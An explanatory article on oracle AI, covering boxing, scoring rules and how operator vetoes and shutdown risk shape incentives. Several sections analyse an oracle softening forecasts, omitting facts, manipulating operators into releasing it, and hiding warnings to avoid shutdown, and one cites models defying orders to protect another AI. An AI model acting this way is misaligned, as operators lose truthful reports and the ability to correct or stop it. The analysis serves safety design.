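# Oracle AI: systems that answer questions without acting, and the incentives that shape their answers

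## What is an oracle AI, and how could answers alone do harm?

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms or network connection. People type in a question, the system returns text, and any further effects come from people reading that text. The proposal comes from the study of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Its supporters hoped to benefit from such a system's knowledge without giving it the means to act.

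In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts advanced AI into four types, which Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be far in the future. A tool is software without goals of its own, like a spreadsheet. The types overlap because each can stand in for the others. A genie commanded only to answer questions works as an oracle, and an oracle can print step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done. The types therefore differ less in what they make possible than in which precautions suit them. For example, a system that only prints text is easier to contain than one that operates machinery. Whether a very capable oracle could be a mere tool is disputed.

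### Why people proposed oracles

pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, in *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, credit Bostrom with the name. He was discussing the idea by December 2005. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, wrote that its potential advantage lay in the goal, which seemed easier to specify. The rival plan at the time was to build an AI that would remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they had thought about it long and well. Nobody knew how to write that down. An oracle's goal seemed to fit in a sentence: find the most accurate answer you can within five seconds, using only these circuits and these sources, and print it on ten pages.

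Bostrom expected an oracle to be useful for practical requests, such as drugs to cure cancer, and for advice before people did something they could not undo. For example, they could ask what would happen if they built a more ambitious AI. He had no settled opinion on whether an oracle was the best option.

Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A mathematical proof may take great ingenuity to discover, but a simple mechanical procedure can verify each line. For such questions, people could use an oracle they did not trust at all.

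A later argument for oracles rests on political disagreement. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, imagines libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to put its own values into its machine, so the machines would differ. But all the groups would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong roughly measures difficulty by the length of the description a machine needs, and concludes that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. He warns against taking the estimate too literally. The estimate also assumes that "answers accurately" is a short instruction, which is doubtful.

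By 2008, people had suggested oracle AI so often that Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, could describe the usual argument that an AI which only answers questions will need no goals. He replied that good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. To find one, a system has to plan what information to gather and which methods to use, and that takes a powerful search, whatever one calls it. He objected that the phrase "do nothing except answer, in the way the programmers meant" hides a hard technical problem, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible. For instance, no physical machine can obey a flat ban on all other effects, since even a spinning hard drive slightly moves the things around it.

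### What the 2012 study concluded

The longest early treatment of oracle AI is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*. It defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and reviews ways people might control one. Armstrong's shorter 2013 paper draws on that work and describes a set-up in which the AI runs on a machine inside a physical enclosure, perhaps a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The AI has no manipulators, and people exchange only text messages with it. Its operators can limit what goes in and out, and can reset it after each run so that it cannot carry a long plan from one question to the next.

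Armstrong thinks all of this is worth doing because it closes off the many physical routes of escape. It does not prevent harm from the text of the oracle's answers. He also expects little from restricting what the oracle learns about the outside world, since a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions alone, and its operators could not tell how much.

The remaining risk is in the content of the answers, and the first difficulty is defining "accurate". If someone asks whether it will rain tomorrow, the operators can check the answer the next day. But thousands of true statements would count as answers to a question about how to treat a cancer, and most of them would help nobody. The designers then need a rule for ranking true answers by how informative they are to a particular human reader.

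Written rules depend on definitions that are hard to get right. Armstrong notes that to tell a machine to stay in its box, a programmer must define the machine, including whether a slightly modified copy counts, or a set of separate programs that together behave as it would. The programmer must also define staying in the box in a way that lets waste heat out but not a laser beam. If the machine later arrives at a better theory of physics, the terms in its rules may turn out not to refer to anything.

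The alternative is to let the machine learn from human feedback which answers are good. This avoids the need for definitions, but the ratings measure what people approve of, so a system can raise them by becoming more accurate or by becoming better at influencing people. Armstrong observes that this kind of training teaches social engineering, the skill of using psychology to get people to do things.

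The operators are therefore a weak point themselves. Armstrong writes that a very capable oracle could offer a world without hunger or disease, so even well-meaning operators might release it. It could also supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or an economy could come to depend on it so heavily that nobody would dare to turn it off. The direct evidence on persuasion is thin. Armstrong reports informal role-play experiments in which a person playing the boxed AI persuaded the person guarding it to release it in three of five attempts.

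Operators may also put a well-behaved oracle to bad use. Bostrom argued in 2005 that those who could question an oracle would hold a very powerful position, and that the right to ask would need limits. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show that such limits may be needed even if the oracle is meant to give only advice that helps well-meaning people. They model a contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss and an AI gives both the same advice. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one place. If both pick the right place, they split the treasure. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If only the defender learns the location, the defender's share rises to three quarters, but if both learn it, the share falls back to a half. They also prove,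 for a broad class of such games, that if public advice always lets the defender work out the best defence, it also lets an attacker work out the best attack, provided the attacker has at least as much computing ability as the defender and enough to solve certain systems of equations. They acknowledge that real conflicts rarely fit this model exactly, but the result supports Bostrom's instinct that who may ask matters as much as what the oracle answers.

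Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom ended with a cautious verdict. An oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

### Rewards and scoring rules

A more exact account depends on what the system is built to do, which in most work on oracles is to maximise a reward. A reward is a number that a system's training or design pushes it to make as large as possible. The word doesn't imply pleasure or payment. An episode is one round of question, answer and reward, after which the operators reset the oracle or switch it off.

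Forecasts are the easiest answers to reward, because the world eventually supplies the correct one. Suppose a banking regulator asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail within a year. The oracle replies with a forecast, a number between 0 and 1. A year later the operators record the outcome as 1 if the bank has failed and 0 if it has survived, and they compute the reward:

reward = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

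A forecast of 0 for a bank that survives earns the full 1 point. The same forecast for a bank that fails earns nothing. Now suppose that the oracle's own best estimate of the chance of failure is 30 percent. Different forecasts then bring different rewards on average:

| Forecast | Reward if the bank survives | Reward if it fails | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
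| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast does best whatever the oracle's estimate. If p is that estimate and f is the forecast, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (f − p)². The forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero when f equals p and reduces the reward otherwise. This makes the rule a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating what it believes.

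Many reasonable-looking rules lack the property. If the regulator scored each forecast as 1 minus the unsquared distance between outcome and forecast, an oracle that believed the risk was 0.3 would score 0.58 on average by reporting 0.3 and 0.70 by reporting 0. It would therefore do best to report no risk. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses proper scoring rules for any measurable quantity, such as a share price in three months. The best forecast is then the quantity's expected value.

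The guarantee requires that the forecast affect neither the outcome nor whether anyone scores it. Weather forecasts meet both conditions, but an oracle's answers may meet neither if people act on them.

### Why a reward-maximiser might manipulate its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the basic worry with a simple model. An oracle receives a question and can give any of a number of ordinary answers, each of which ends the episode with some reward. It can also give one special answer, *e*, that eventually leads people to release it from confinement. They assume that release brings the maximum possible reward and everything else brings strictly less. A system that picks the answer with the highest reward will therefore pick *e*, even without malice or a desire for freedom.

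Release is certain in their model, but it need not be. Suppose the average reward is 0.79 for the honest forecast about the bank, 1 for release, and 0.5 for *e* if it doesn't persuade the operators to release the system. Then *e* has the higher expected reward if its chance of success is above 58 percent. If a released system could raise its reward to 10, a chance of about 3 percent would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the required chance of success depends on the reward from release.

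The argument depends on several assumptions. There must be an answer the oracle can give that would lead operators to hand over more control, and the oracle must be capable enough to find it. More control must bring more reward, as it would if the oracle could then secure a high score for itself. The reward must also not yet be settled when operators hand over control. If they shut an oracle down before anyone reads its answer, and give it no reward afterwards, it cannot gain from what readers do. The design known as the counterfactual oracle starts from this idea. Finally, the oracle must choose its answers by the reward they will lead to, including any that comes through people's reactions.

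That last assumption is the most open to challenge. A program may produce good forecasts because training fitted it to past data, without ever comparing the consequences of printing different answers. The argument does not apply to such a program, but it does apply to a system that searches over possible answers and ranks them by expected reward, even if nobody designed that system to manipulate people.

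Armstrong and O'Rourke do not say that real systems will meet all these conditions. They point out that nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily answers can manipulate people, so they assume the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence inside an otherwise perfect box. They reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to test designs, but it does not estimate how likely any actual oracle is to behave this way. They mention news aggregation programs as a weak present-day relative, because these programs influence users by delivering stories that reinforce what those users already think.

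An oracle can also gain influence gradually, over many answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser whose user gradually stops checking the advice, like a driver who relies on navigation until they can no longer find the way alone. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice, because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. The second lowers approval now but raises it in every later round, so it increases total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. With one set of numbers, the best policy always gives the most helpful answer when sessions last fifteen rounds, but includes building dependence when they last sixteen.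 Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and the exact threshold means little, but the model shows how the same system with the same reward can behave well or badly depending on how long an episode lasts.

### The regulator and the bank

The question about the bank looks harmless because it has a definite answer within a year and a proper scoring rule for grading the forecast. Suppose again that the oracle's best estimate is 30 percent if nobody hears the forecast.

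That figure would alarm a regulator who thought the bank was sound. The staff may conclude that the oracle is malfunctioning, erase the answer and perhaps switch the machine off. If an erased answer earns no reward, the oracle's choice of forecast affects whether it is scored at all, which violates the second condition for honest scoring.

Suppose instead that the staff keep the answer and word of it gets out. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so no bank can repay all its depositors at once. Depositors who hear of a 30 percent chance of failure have good reason to withdraw their money while they still can, and if enough of them do, a bank that would have lasted the year fails within days. A truthful answer that people believe is enough to cause this harm, without any manipulation or escape. The first condition has also failed, because the forecast has changed the outcome. Once the run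 begins, the chance of failure may be 80 percent, so a regulator who looks back will find the original answer too low, although it was the best available estimate before anyone read it.

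## What does an oracle learn if it is rewarded only for answers its operators keep?

An obvious precaution against harmful answers is to have the operators read each answer before anyone uses it and erase any they find dangerous or unacceptable. If the oracle is rewarded only for kept answers, it receives its ordinary score when the operators keep an answer and nothing when they erase it.

The scheme is appealing because the operators can veto any answer the oracle produces. They don't have to write down a definition of "dangerous", only recognise a dangerous answer when they see one. The scheme also seems to give the oracle the right incentive, since it gets no reward for erased answers and should learn to stop producing them.

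The scheme has no established name. The LessWrong wiki entry by pedrochaves and colleagues lists dozens of forum posts about oracles, and none of the titles mentions it. But its incentives can be derived in a few lines from the definition of a proper scoring rule.

### How the veto changes the best forecast

Take the regulator's question about the bank again, and suppose that nobody outside the office hears the forecast, so that it cannot start a run. Suppose also that the staff know nothing about the bank's prospects that the oracle does not. The oracle's average reward for a forecast is then a product:

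expected reward = chance that the staff keep the forecast × expected score of the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle also receives a score multiplied by 1 in some episodes and by 0 in the rest. But in their design a random draw picks the episodes, so the chance that the score counts is the same for every answer and doesn't affect which answer is best. Here the staff choose after reading the forecast, so that chance depends on the forecast's content.

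Suppose the honest forecast is 30 percent, which alarms the staff, so they keep it only 40 percent of the time. If the forecast is 5 percent, they keep it 95 percent of the time. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.79, so its expected reward is 0.4 × 0.79, or 0.316. The forecast of 5 percent has a lower expected score, 0.7275, but its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.7275, or about 0.691, which is more than twice as much. The honest forecast would have the higher expected reward only if the staff kept it at least about 87.5 percent of the time.

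A much milder reaction would still distort the forecast. Because the scoring rule squares the error, moving from 30 to 29 percent lowers the expected score by only 0.0001. If the staff are even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to keep the lower forecast, the oracle gains roughly eight times what it loses. Suppose the staff always keep a forecast of 0, keep a forecast of 30 percent 97 percent of the time, and the chance of keeping falls steadily in between. The oracle then maximizes its expected reward by forecasting about 26 percent. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the oracle believes only if the staff are equally likely to keep every forecast.

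Staff who understood this might try to correct for it by reading 26 percent as 30. That cannot work if they erase every answer above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 10 percent, the oracle does best to report 10 percent both for a bank whose risk it estimates at 12 percent and for one whose risk it estimates at 80 percent. Staff then cannot tell the two banks apart from the reports, and the risk is understated most for the bank in most danger.

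### What an erased answer pays

When every forecast receives a score, adding the same constant to all the scores does not change which forecast is best. Many people therefore drop the 1 from the rule and treat the squared error as a penalty, so that a perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. With a veto, dropping the 1 reverses the incentive, because an erased answer still scores 0, which is now the highest possible score.

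The table compares the two versions for the same bank, adding a forecast of 100 percent that the staff almost always erase as absurd.

| Forecast | Chance that staff keep it | Expected reward, scores from 0 to 1 | Expected reward, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95% | 0.691 | −0.259 |
| 30 percent | 40% | 0.316 | −0.084 |
| 100 percent | 1% | 0.003 | −0.007 |

An oracle that receives positive scores does best to reassure the staff, while one that receives penalties does best to give an answer so outrageous that the staff throw it away. A designer could switch the oracle from one behaviour to the other by changing a constant that textbooks treat as a matter of convenience.

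### Softened forecasts, omissions and persuasion

Softening a forecast does reduce the oracle's reward for accuracy. Suppose the chance that the staff keep a forecast falls in a straight line through the two points in the example, 95 percent for a forecast of 5 percent and 40 percent for a forecast of 30 percent. The forecast that earns the most reward is then just under 3 percent, the highest figure that the staff always keep. A lower forecast would be less accurate and no more likely to be kept. The eventual outcome therefore limits how far the oracle's report strays from its estimate, but only loosely in this case.

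An oracle can get more reward by leaving things out. Suppose the regulator asks for a written account of the bank's condition and scores each statement in it for truth. The staff keep a full account, which mentions a large hidden loss, 40 percent of the time. They keep a shorter account that omits the loss 95 percent of the time. The shorter account still gets full marks because every sentence in it is true. To make the oracle favor the full account, the operators would have to score completeness so heavily that the shorter account, if kept, received less than about 42 percent of the full account's reward. They would also need some way to learn of the omitted loss.

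Persuasion raises the other factor in the product, the chance that the staff keep a given answer. This can favour honesty. If a soothing explanation got the staff to keep the honest forecast of 30 percent nine times in ten, that forecast would bring an average reward of 0.711, more than the forecast of 5 percent. An oracle that could persuade the staff to keep any answer would have no reason to soften its forecasts. But the staff's veto would then stop nothing, including the special answer in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model that leads people to release the oracle. The danger is greatest for requests such as advice, where no later outcome corrects the operators' opinion.

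A system trained on people's verdicts may also learn to say whatever those people believe, even if nobody meant to reward persuasion. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical in which trainers mark a language model's answers right or wrong. The trainers accept "nothing" as the answer to a question about a superstition, but reject it for a question about putting a fork in an electrical socket. The rule "tell the truth" fits those marks, but so does "give the answer that would win the most votes on a question-and-answer website". If the trainers hold a false belief, their marks will favour a rule such as "say what the trainers think is true" over honesty.

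Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, makes a stronger claim about reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If the reward depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. No supervisor catches everything, so some lies earn reward, and Byrnes expects a capable system to learn to be honest except when it can lie undetected. He thinks this change can be gradual, from flattery to manipulation, or from leaving out a borderline detail to hiding evidence of what it has done.

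Byrnes argues that existing systems already learn rules with exceptions. For instance, a game-playing program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. This is his answer to the objection that training should find "be honest" before "be honest unless you can get away with it" because the first rule is simpler. He concedes that his argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find the behaviour with the highest reward. He also distinguishes the systems he fears from chatbots adjusted with human ratings, whose abilities come mostly from an earlier stage of training. The bank calculation relies on much less than his full argument. It shows which forecast earns the most reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces that forecast.

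### Scoring the answers that operators erase

The most direct fix is to separate the veto from the reward. The staff can still erase a forecast so that nobody acts on it, but a sealed automatic system records it first. A year later, that system checks whether the bank failed and gives the oracle its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design already needs such a system for the episodes in which nobody reads the answer. Under automatic scoring, a forecast of 30 percent gets an average score of 0.79 whether or not the staff like it, so the oracle again does best by reporting its true estimate.

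The operators may not want to track every erased answer, especially if checking one takes work. If they check only some and give the ordinary reward for those, much of the problem remains. In the bank example, they would have to score about 86 percent of erased forecasts before a forecast of 30 percent earned the oracle more on average than a forecast of 5 percent. They can check fewer if they increase the reward for each one they check. For example, if they pick one erased forecast in ten at random and reward the oracle with ten times its score, each erased forecast earns its ordinary score on average.

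Research on decision markets uses the same device. In a decision market, people forecast the results of several possible actions, and a decision maker picks one. Nobody sees what the other actions would have led to, so forecasts about them go unscored. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe the standard solution. The decision maker chooses at random, favoring actions that look better, and divides each payment by the probability of choosing that action. If an action with a 40 percent chance is chosen, its forecast earns two and a half times the ordinary score, which exactly offsets the 60 percent chance of earning nothing.

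According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a market of this kind strictly rewards honesty if and only if the decision is random and gives every action some chance of being chosen. Applied directly to a veto, this condition would require operators to keep even the most dangerous answers occasionally. The random check avoids this problem for forecasts, because the sealed system can score an erased forecast without anyone using it.

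Many answers can't be scored automatically because someone has to act on them first. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the episodes that determine the reward. If operators erase a proposed treatment because they think it might kill the patient, they would still have to give it to someone to score the proposal fairly. Automatic scoring therefore works best for questions about events that will happen anyway and worst for plans, which are often the answers operators most need to be able to veto.

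*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a method that needs no random decision. Several people report without seeing one another's reports, and a fixed rule combines them. Because nobody can predict what the rule will select, honesty can still be strictly best under certain technical conditions. A regulator could try this with several oracles, but copies of the same program might predict one another's reports well enough to remove the uncertainty the method needs.

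Making rewards larger and rarer also makes them riskier for the oracle. This does not matter to a system that maximises its average reward, but *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a forecaster who dislikes risk may misreport even under the ordinary squared-error rule. A forecast of 50 percent earns 0.75 whatever happens to the bank, so a cautious enough forecaster prefers it to an honest forecast whose score is higher on average but less certain.

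### Paying the oracle when operators erase an answer

Operators who cannot score erased answers can still give the oracle a fixed reward for each one, which reduces what it loses from erasure. But the right amount depends on the oracle's estimate, so the operators would have to know the answer already to set it exactly. An oracle that estimates a 30 percent risk expects a reward of 0.79 from an honest forecast that the operators keep, so a fixed reward of 0.79 would exactly make up for erasure. With the same fixed reward, an oracle that estimates 10 percent would still lose from erasure, because it expects 0.91 from a kept forecast, and an oracle that estimates 50 percent would gain from erasure, because it expects only 0.75.

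Giving erased answers a score of 0.75 is a reasonable compromise, because an honest forecast that the staff keep never has a lower expected score. In the bank example, the honest forecast then scores 0.766 on average and the forecast of 5 percent scores 0.729. The oracle still has some incentive to soften its forecast. With the straight line used earlier, its best forecast is about 23 percent, compared with just under 3 percent when erased answers score zero. However, a worthless answer now scores at least three quarters of the maximum if the staff erase it, so the oracle gains less from working out a good one.

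An oracle may also gain from a kept answer in ways unrelated to its score. In Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster how likely rain is. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, and proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The forecaster does not need to know the mayor's threshold for renting the hall, because the deduction cancels the gain whatever the mayor decides.

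Operators make the same kind of decision when they keep or erase an answer, but the remedy doesn't fully apply. Boutilier's mayor learns whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, whereas operators who erase an answer may never learn whether it was right. The deduction therefore works only if they also score the answers they erase.

They also have to know precisely how much the oracle gains. Under the squared-error rule, misstating a probability by 10 percentage points lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so an uncorrected gain of 0.01 is enough to offset the loss. Boutilier proves limits of this kind for a wide class of rules. He also notes that the incentive to misreport is strongest near the mayor's threshold, where either choice is about equally good for her, so the resulting mistakes do her little harm. This is less reassuring for the bank, because frightened staff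 may erase forecasts that they had good reason to keep.

Boutilier finds that keeping the operators' criteria secret weakens the oracle's incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. An oracle that doesn't know the exact threshold still has reason to believe that lower forecasts are more likely to be kept, and in the earlier calculation even a slight belief of that sort was enough to shift the report.

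### Changing who decides, or when

The regulator could let someone outside the office, with no responsibility for the bank, decide which answers to keep. A calmer reviewer would treat a forecast of 30 percent more like a forecast of 5 percent, so the oracle would gain less by softening its forecasts. But its reward would then depend on what alarms that reviewer. An automated reviewer has the same weakness if its designers train it on human-labelled examples. Byrnes argues that a system able to fool a person could also fool such a reviewer, perhaps more easily, because trained classifiers are known to give strange results on unfamiliar inputs.

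The incentive disappears if the reviewer decides before seeing the answer. For example, a committee might read only the question and refuse requests for weapon designs. The content of an answer then doesn't affect whether the oracle receives its score. But the committee can no longer veto answers, so a dangerous answer to an innocent question would get through.

Waiting for the outcome before deciding which forecasts to keep can make matters worse. Suppose the staff wait until the end of the year, then erase forecasts below 50 percent for banks that failed and above 50 percent for banks that survived. An honest forecast of a 30 percent risk of failure scores 0.91 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, for an average of 0.637. A forecast of 0 scores a full point in the 70 percent of cases where the bank survives, for an average of 0.70. The oracle therefore does best to report no risk.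 Using later outcomes restores the incentive for honesty only if the scoring rule alone determines how those outcomes affect the reward.

### The case for keeping a veto

The veto is still useful as a filter. Suppose that one in a hundred of an oracle's answers is dangerous, and that the operators catch nine in ten of those while wrongly erasing one harmless answer in twenty. Only about one in 940 of the answers they keep is then dangerous. That is a large improvement for a modest loss of answers, and the operators don't need to understand how the oracle works to get it. *Thinking inside the box* and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* both treat precautions as measures to be combined, and a veto is easily added to the others.

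The filter remains this effective only while the oracle's answers are not adapted to it. If each erasure also lowers the oracle's reward, training favours the one dangerous answer in ten that the operators miss. The record of erasures also loses its value, because a fall in their number could mean either that the oracle has become safer or that its dangerous answers have become harder to recognise. For forecasts, it is better to let the operators erase whatever they like and have an automatic system reward the oracle for its score whether or not they erase the answer.

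Rewarding only kept answers is sensible when the operators' verdict is reliable. If they keep a mathematical proof only when a simple program has verified every line, the oracle can raise its chance of reward only by finding a valid proof. The scheme can also be defensible for plans that nobody could safely test. An engineer who asks for a reactor design may reasonably prefer an overly cautious design to rewarding the oracle for plans too dangerous to build. However, the absence of warnings in the answer is then only weak evidence that there is nothing to warn about.

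## Would an oracle withhold a warning so that frightened operators do not shut it down?

An oracle can lose more reward by being shut down than by having an answer erased, because erasure removes at most the reward for that answer, while a shutdown can remove the reward for every later question. Automatic scoring therefore solves only part of the regulator's problem. The oracle keeps its score for a forecast of 30 percent even if the staff erase the forecast, but they may also decide that the machine is broken and retire it.

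The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), predicted that a smart AI would foresee that people want to turn off machines that worry them, and so "would try hard not to make us nervous". An oracle could behave this way if it valued reward from later episodes, even if it had no fear of death.

### How later questions change the best forecast

With automatic scoring, the honest forecast of 30 percent earns 0.79 on average, which is 0.0625 more than a forecast of 5 percent. Now suppose the oracle expects 100 further questions if it stays in service, each worth 0.79, or 79 in total. Reassuring the staff then earns more overall whenever

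extra risk of shutdown × 79 > 0.0625

An extra shutdown risk of about 0.08 percent is enough to cancel the oracle's gain from honesty. If the operators shut it down after one in every thousand alarming forecasts, and never after a reassuring one, the oracle does better by reassuring them.

| Further questions expected | Value of staying in service | Extra shutdown risk that cancels the gain from honesty |
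|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No risk is large enough |
| 1 | 0.79 | 7.9% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.79% |
| 100 | 79 | 0.079% |
| 1,000 | 790 | 0.0079% |

As with erasure, even smaller risks distort the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 0 percent carries no chance of shutdown, and the chance rises steadily to three in ten thousand at a forecast of 30 percent. With 100 questions to come, the oracle's best forecast is about 26 percent.

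Discounting later reward weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. An oracle that values each question half as much as the one before it puts a total value of about 0.79 on all its later questions, so it behaves like an oracle with one question left. The effect disappears only if the oracle gives later reward no weight. Designers can aim for this by confining reward to one episode, so that the oracle tries to score well only on the current question, regardless of whether anyone asks another.

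### What could undermine that confinement

The forecast about the bank is scored a year after the oracle makes it. If retiring the machine cancels the scores still pending, the oracle has a reason to avoid shutdown even within a single episode, so the sealed system has to keep scoring after the machine is gone. Developers could also break the confinement by accident, for instance by comparing several versions of an oracle by total score over a year of service and keeping the best. This would favour versions that soothe the staff, because they stay in service longer and collect more scores.

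A system may also learn to pursue something other than the reward its developers used. If no answer in training affects a later episode, an oracle that aims for a high score on the current question behaves the same as one that aims for high scores for all oracles of its kind. The developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) modelled a related problem, assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with optimal behaviour in the training situations. They showed that in some new situations most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that real systems generalise better; for example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reply to the assumption of equal likelihood, but it helps less here because training of this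 kind contains no example in which the two aims lead to different answers.

There is some evidence that current models act to protect other systems. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an experiment at two University of California campuses in which seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, faced orders that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. Models protected it by defying the orders. The researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models could also have learned the pattern from human writing about protecting others. Whatever the cause, an oracle with this tendency might soften a warning to protect the copy that will answer later questions, even though it would receive no reward for those answers itself.

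### Why operators might discard a working oracle

Staff who retire the machine after an alarming forecast may have good reason to suspect it. Suppose they think there is a 5 percent chance that it is faulty. A faulty machine would report a high risk for half of all banks that look sound, while a working one would do so only for the 2 percent that have hidden losses. After one such report, the chance that the machine is faulty rises to about 57 percent. But if the staff retire it at once, there is a 43 percent chance that they discard a working system just after it has found a hidden loss.

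If an oracle withholds warnings to keep its staff calm, they learn almost nothing from its reassurances. If it reports only one hidden loss in ten, a reassuring forecast should lower their estimate of the chance of such a loss only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. The problem is worst when the staff ask about the oracle itself, because admitting to a dangerous flaw is the answer most likely to get it switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that an AI that accepts shutdown can do only limited damage, because people would stop it as soon as they noticed bad behaviour. That safeguard depends on people noticing, which an oracle prevents if it hides its flaws.

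Operators can reduce panic by agreeing beforehand what to do with an alarming answer. They could pause the machine, keep the answer confidential and test the machine on old cases it has never seen. If a working machine passes 95 percent of the time and a faulty one 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 57 to 22 percent. They could also agree to retire the machine only if it fails tests, never because of the size of a forecast.

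Such rules do more to help the staff than to make the oracle honest. Even if they cut the chance of a panicked shutdown from 20 percent to 1 percent, that is still more than twelve times the level at which the oracle starts to benefit from giving soothing forecasts. Retiring the oracle at a fixed point, such as after its hundredth question, works better because no answer can then lengthen its service. But the operators would also have to promise never to stop it early, which they should not do for a machine that might turn out to be dangerous.

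### Compensation for being switched off

If operators must be able to switch the oracle off, designers can try to change how much it cares about being shut down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting several seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of its actions and has no separate objection to interfering with the button. An oracle could interfere through its answers, reassuring operators if it expects more reward from staying on and alarming them if it expects more from being shut down.

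Compensation is meant to keep shutdown from changing the oracle's total reward. When operators switch the oracle off, they credit it with the reward it would otherwise have expected to earn, which is 79 in the bank example. The honest forecast is then the oracle's best choice again. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work by Soares and colleagues on adjusting an agent's goals in this way. That work found that, at best, the agent becomes indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

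Roughly correct compensation for shutdown removes most of the problem. If operators give the oracle 78 instead of 79, it gains from forecasting 5 percent instead of 30 percent only if the honest forecast raises the risk of shutdown by more than 6.25 percentage points. If they give it 80, the oracle gains from being shut down, so it would do better to forecast 55 percent than 30 percent if the higher forecast raised that risk by more than 6.25 percentage points. Operators would also have to estimate the value of questions that nobody will ever ask. An oracle that is indifferent to shutdown also has no incentive to tell them if the off switch stops working.

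Another approach is to give the agent preferences only between futures of the same length. For an oracle, the honest forecast is best whether no questions follow or exactly 100 do, so it would have no reason to misreport. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained small game-playing agents towards such preferences by rewarding them for making short and long games equally likely. He objects that these agents perform worse whenever a longer game would be more useful. That seems acceptable for an oracle, since nobody needs it to prolong its own service. The training method is more worrying, because an oracle that learned to make shutdown and survival equally likely might adjust its forecasts to do so.

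### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give the machine a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their model, a robot wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacked.

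An oracle that answers honestly leaves the shutdown decision to its operators instead of in effect making it for them with a soothing answer. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its continued service is worth 10 to them and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50. If it soothes them into keeping it, they gain 4 on average. If it is honest and they judge correctly, they keep it only when it is useful and gain 9 on average. That advantage doesn't include the value of the warning itself.

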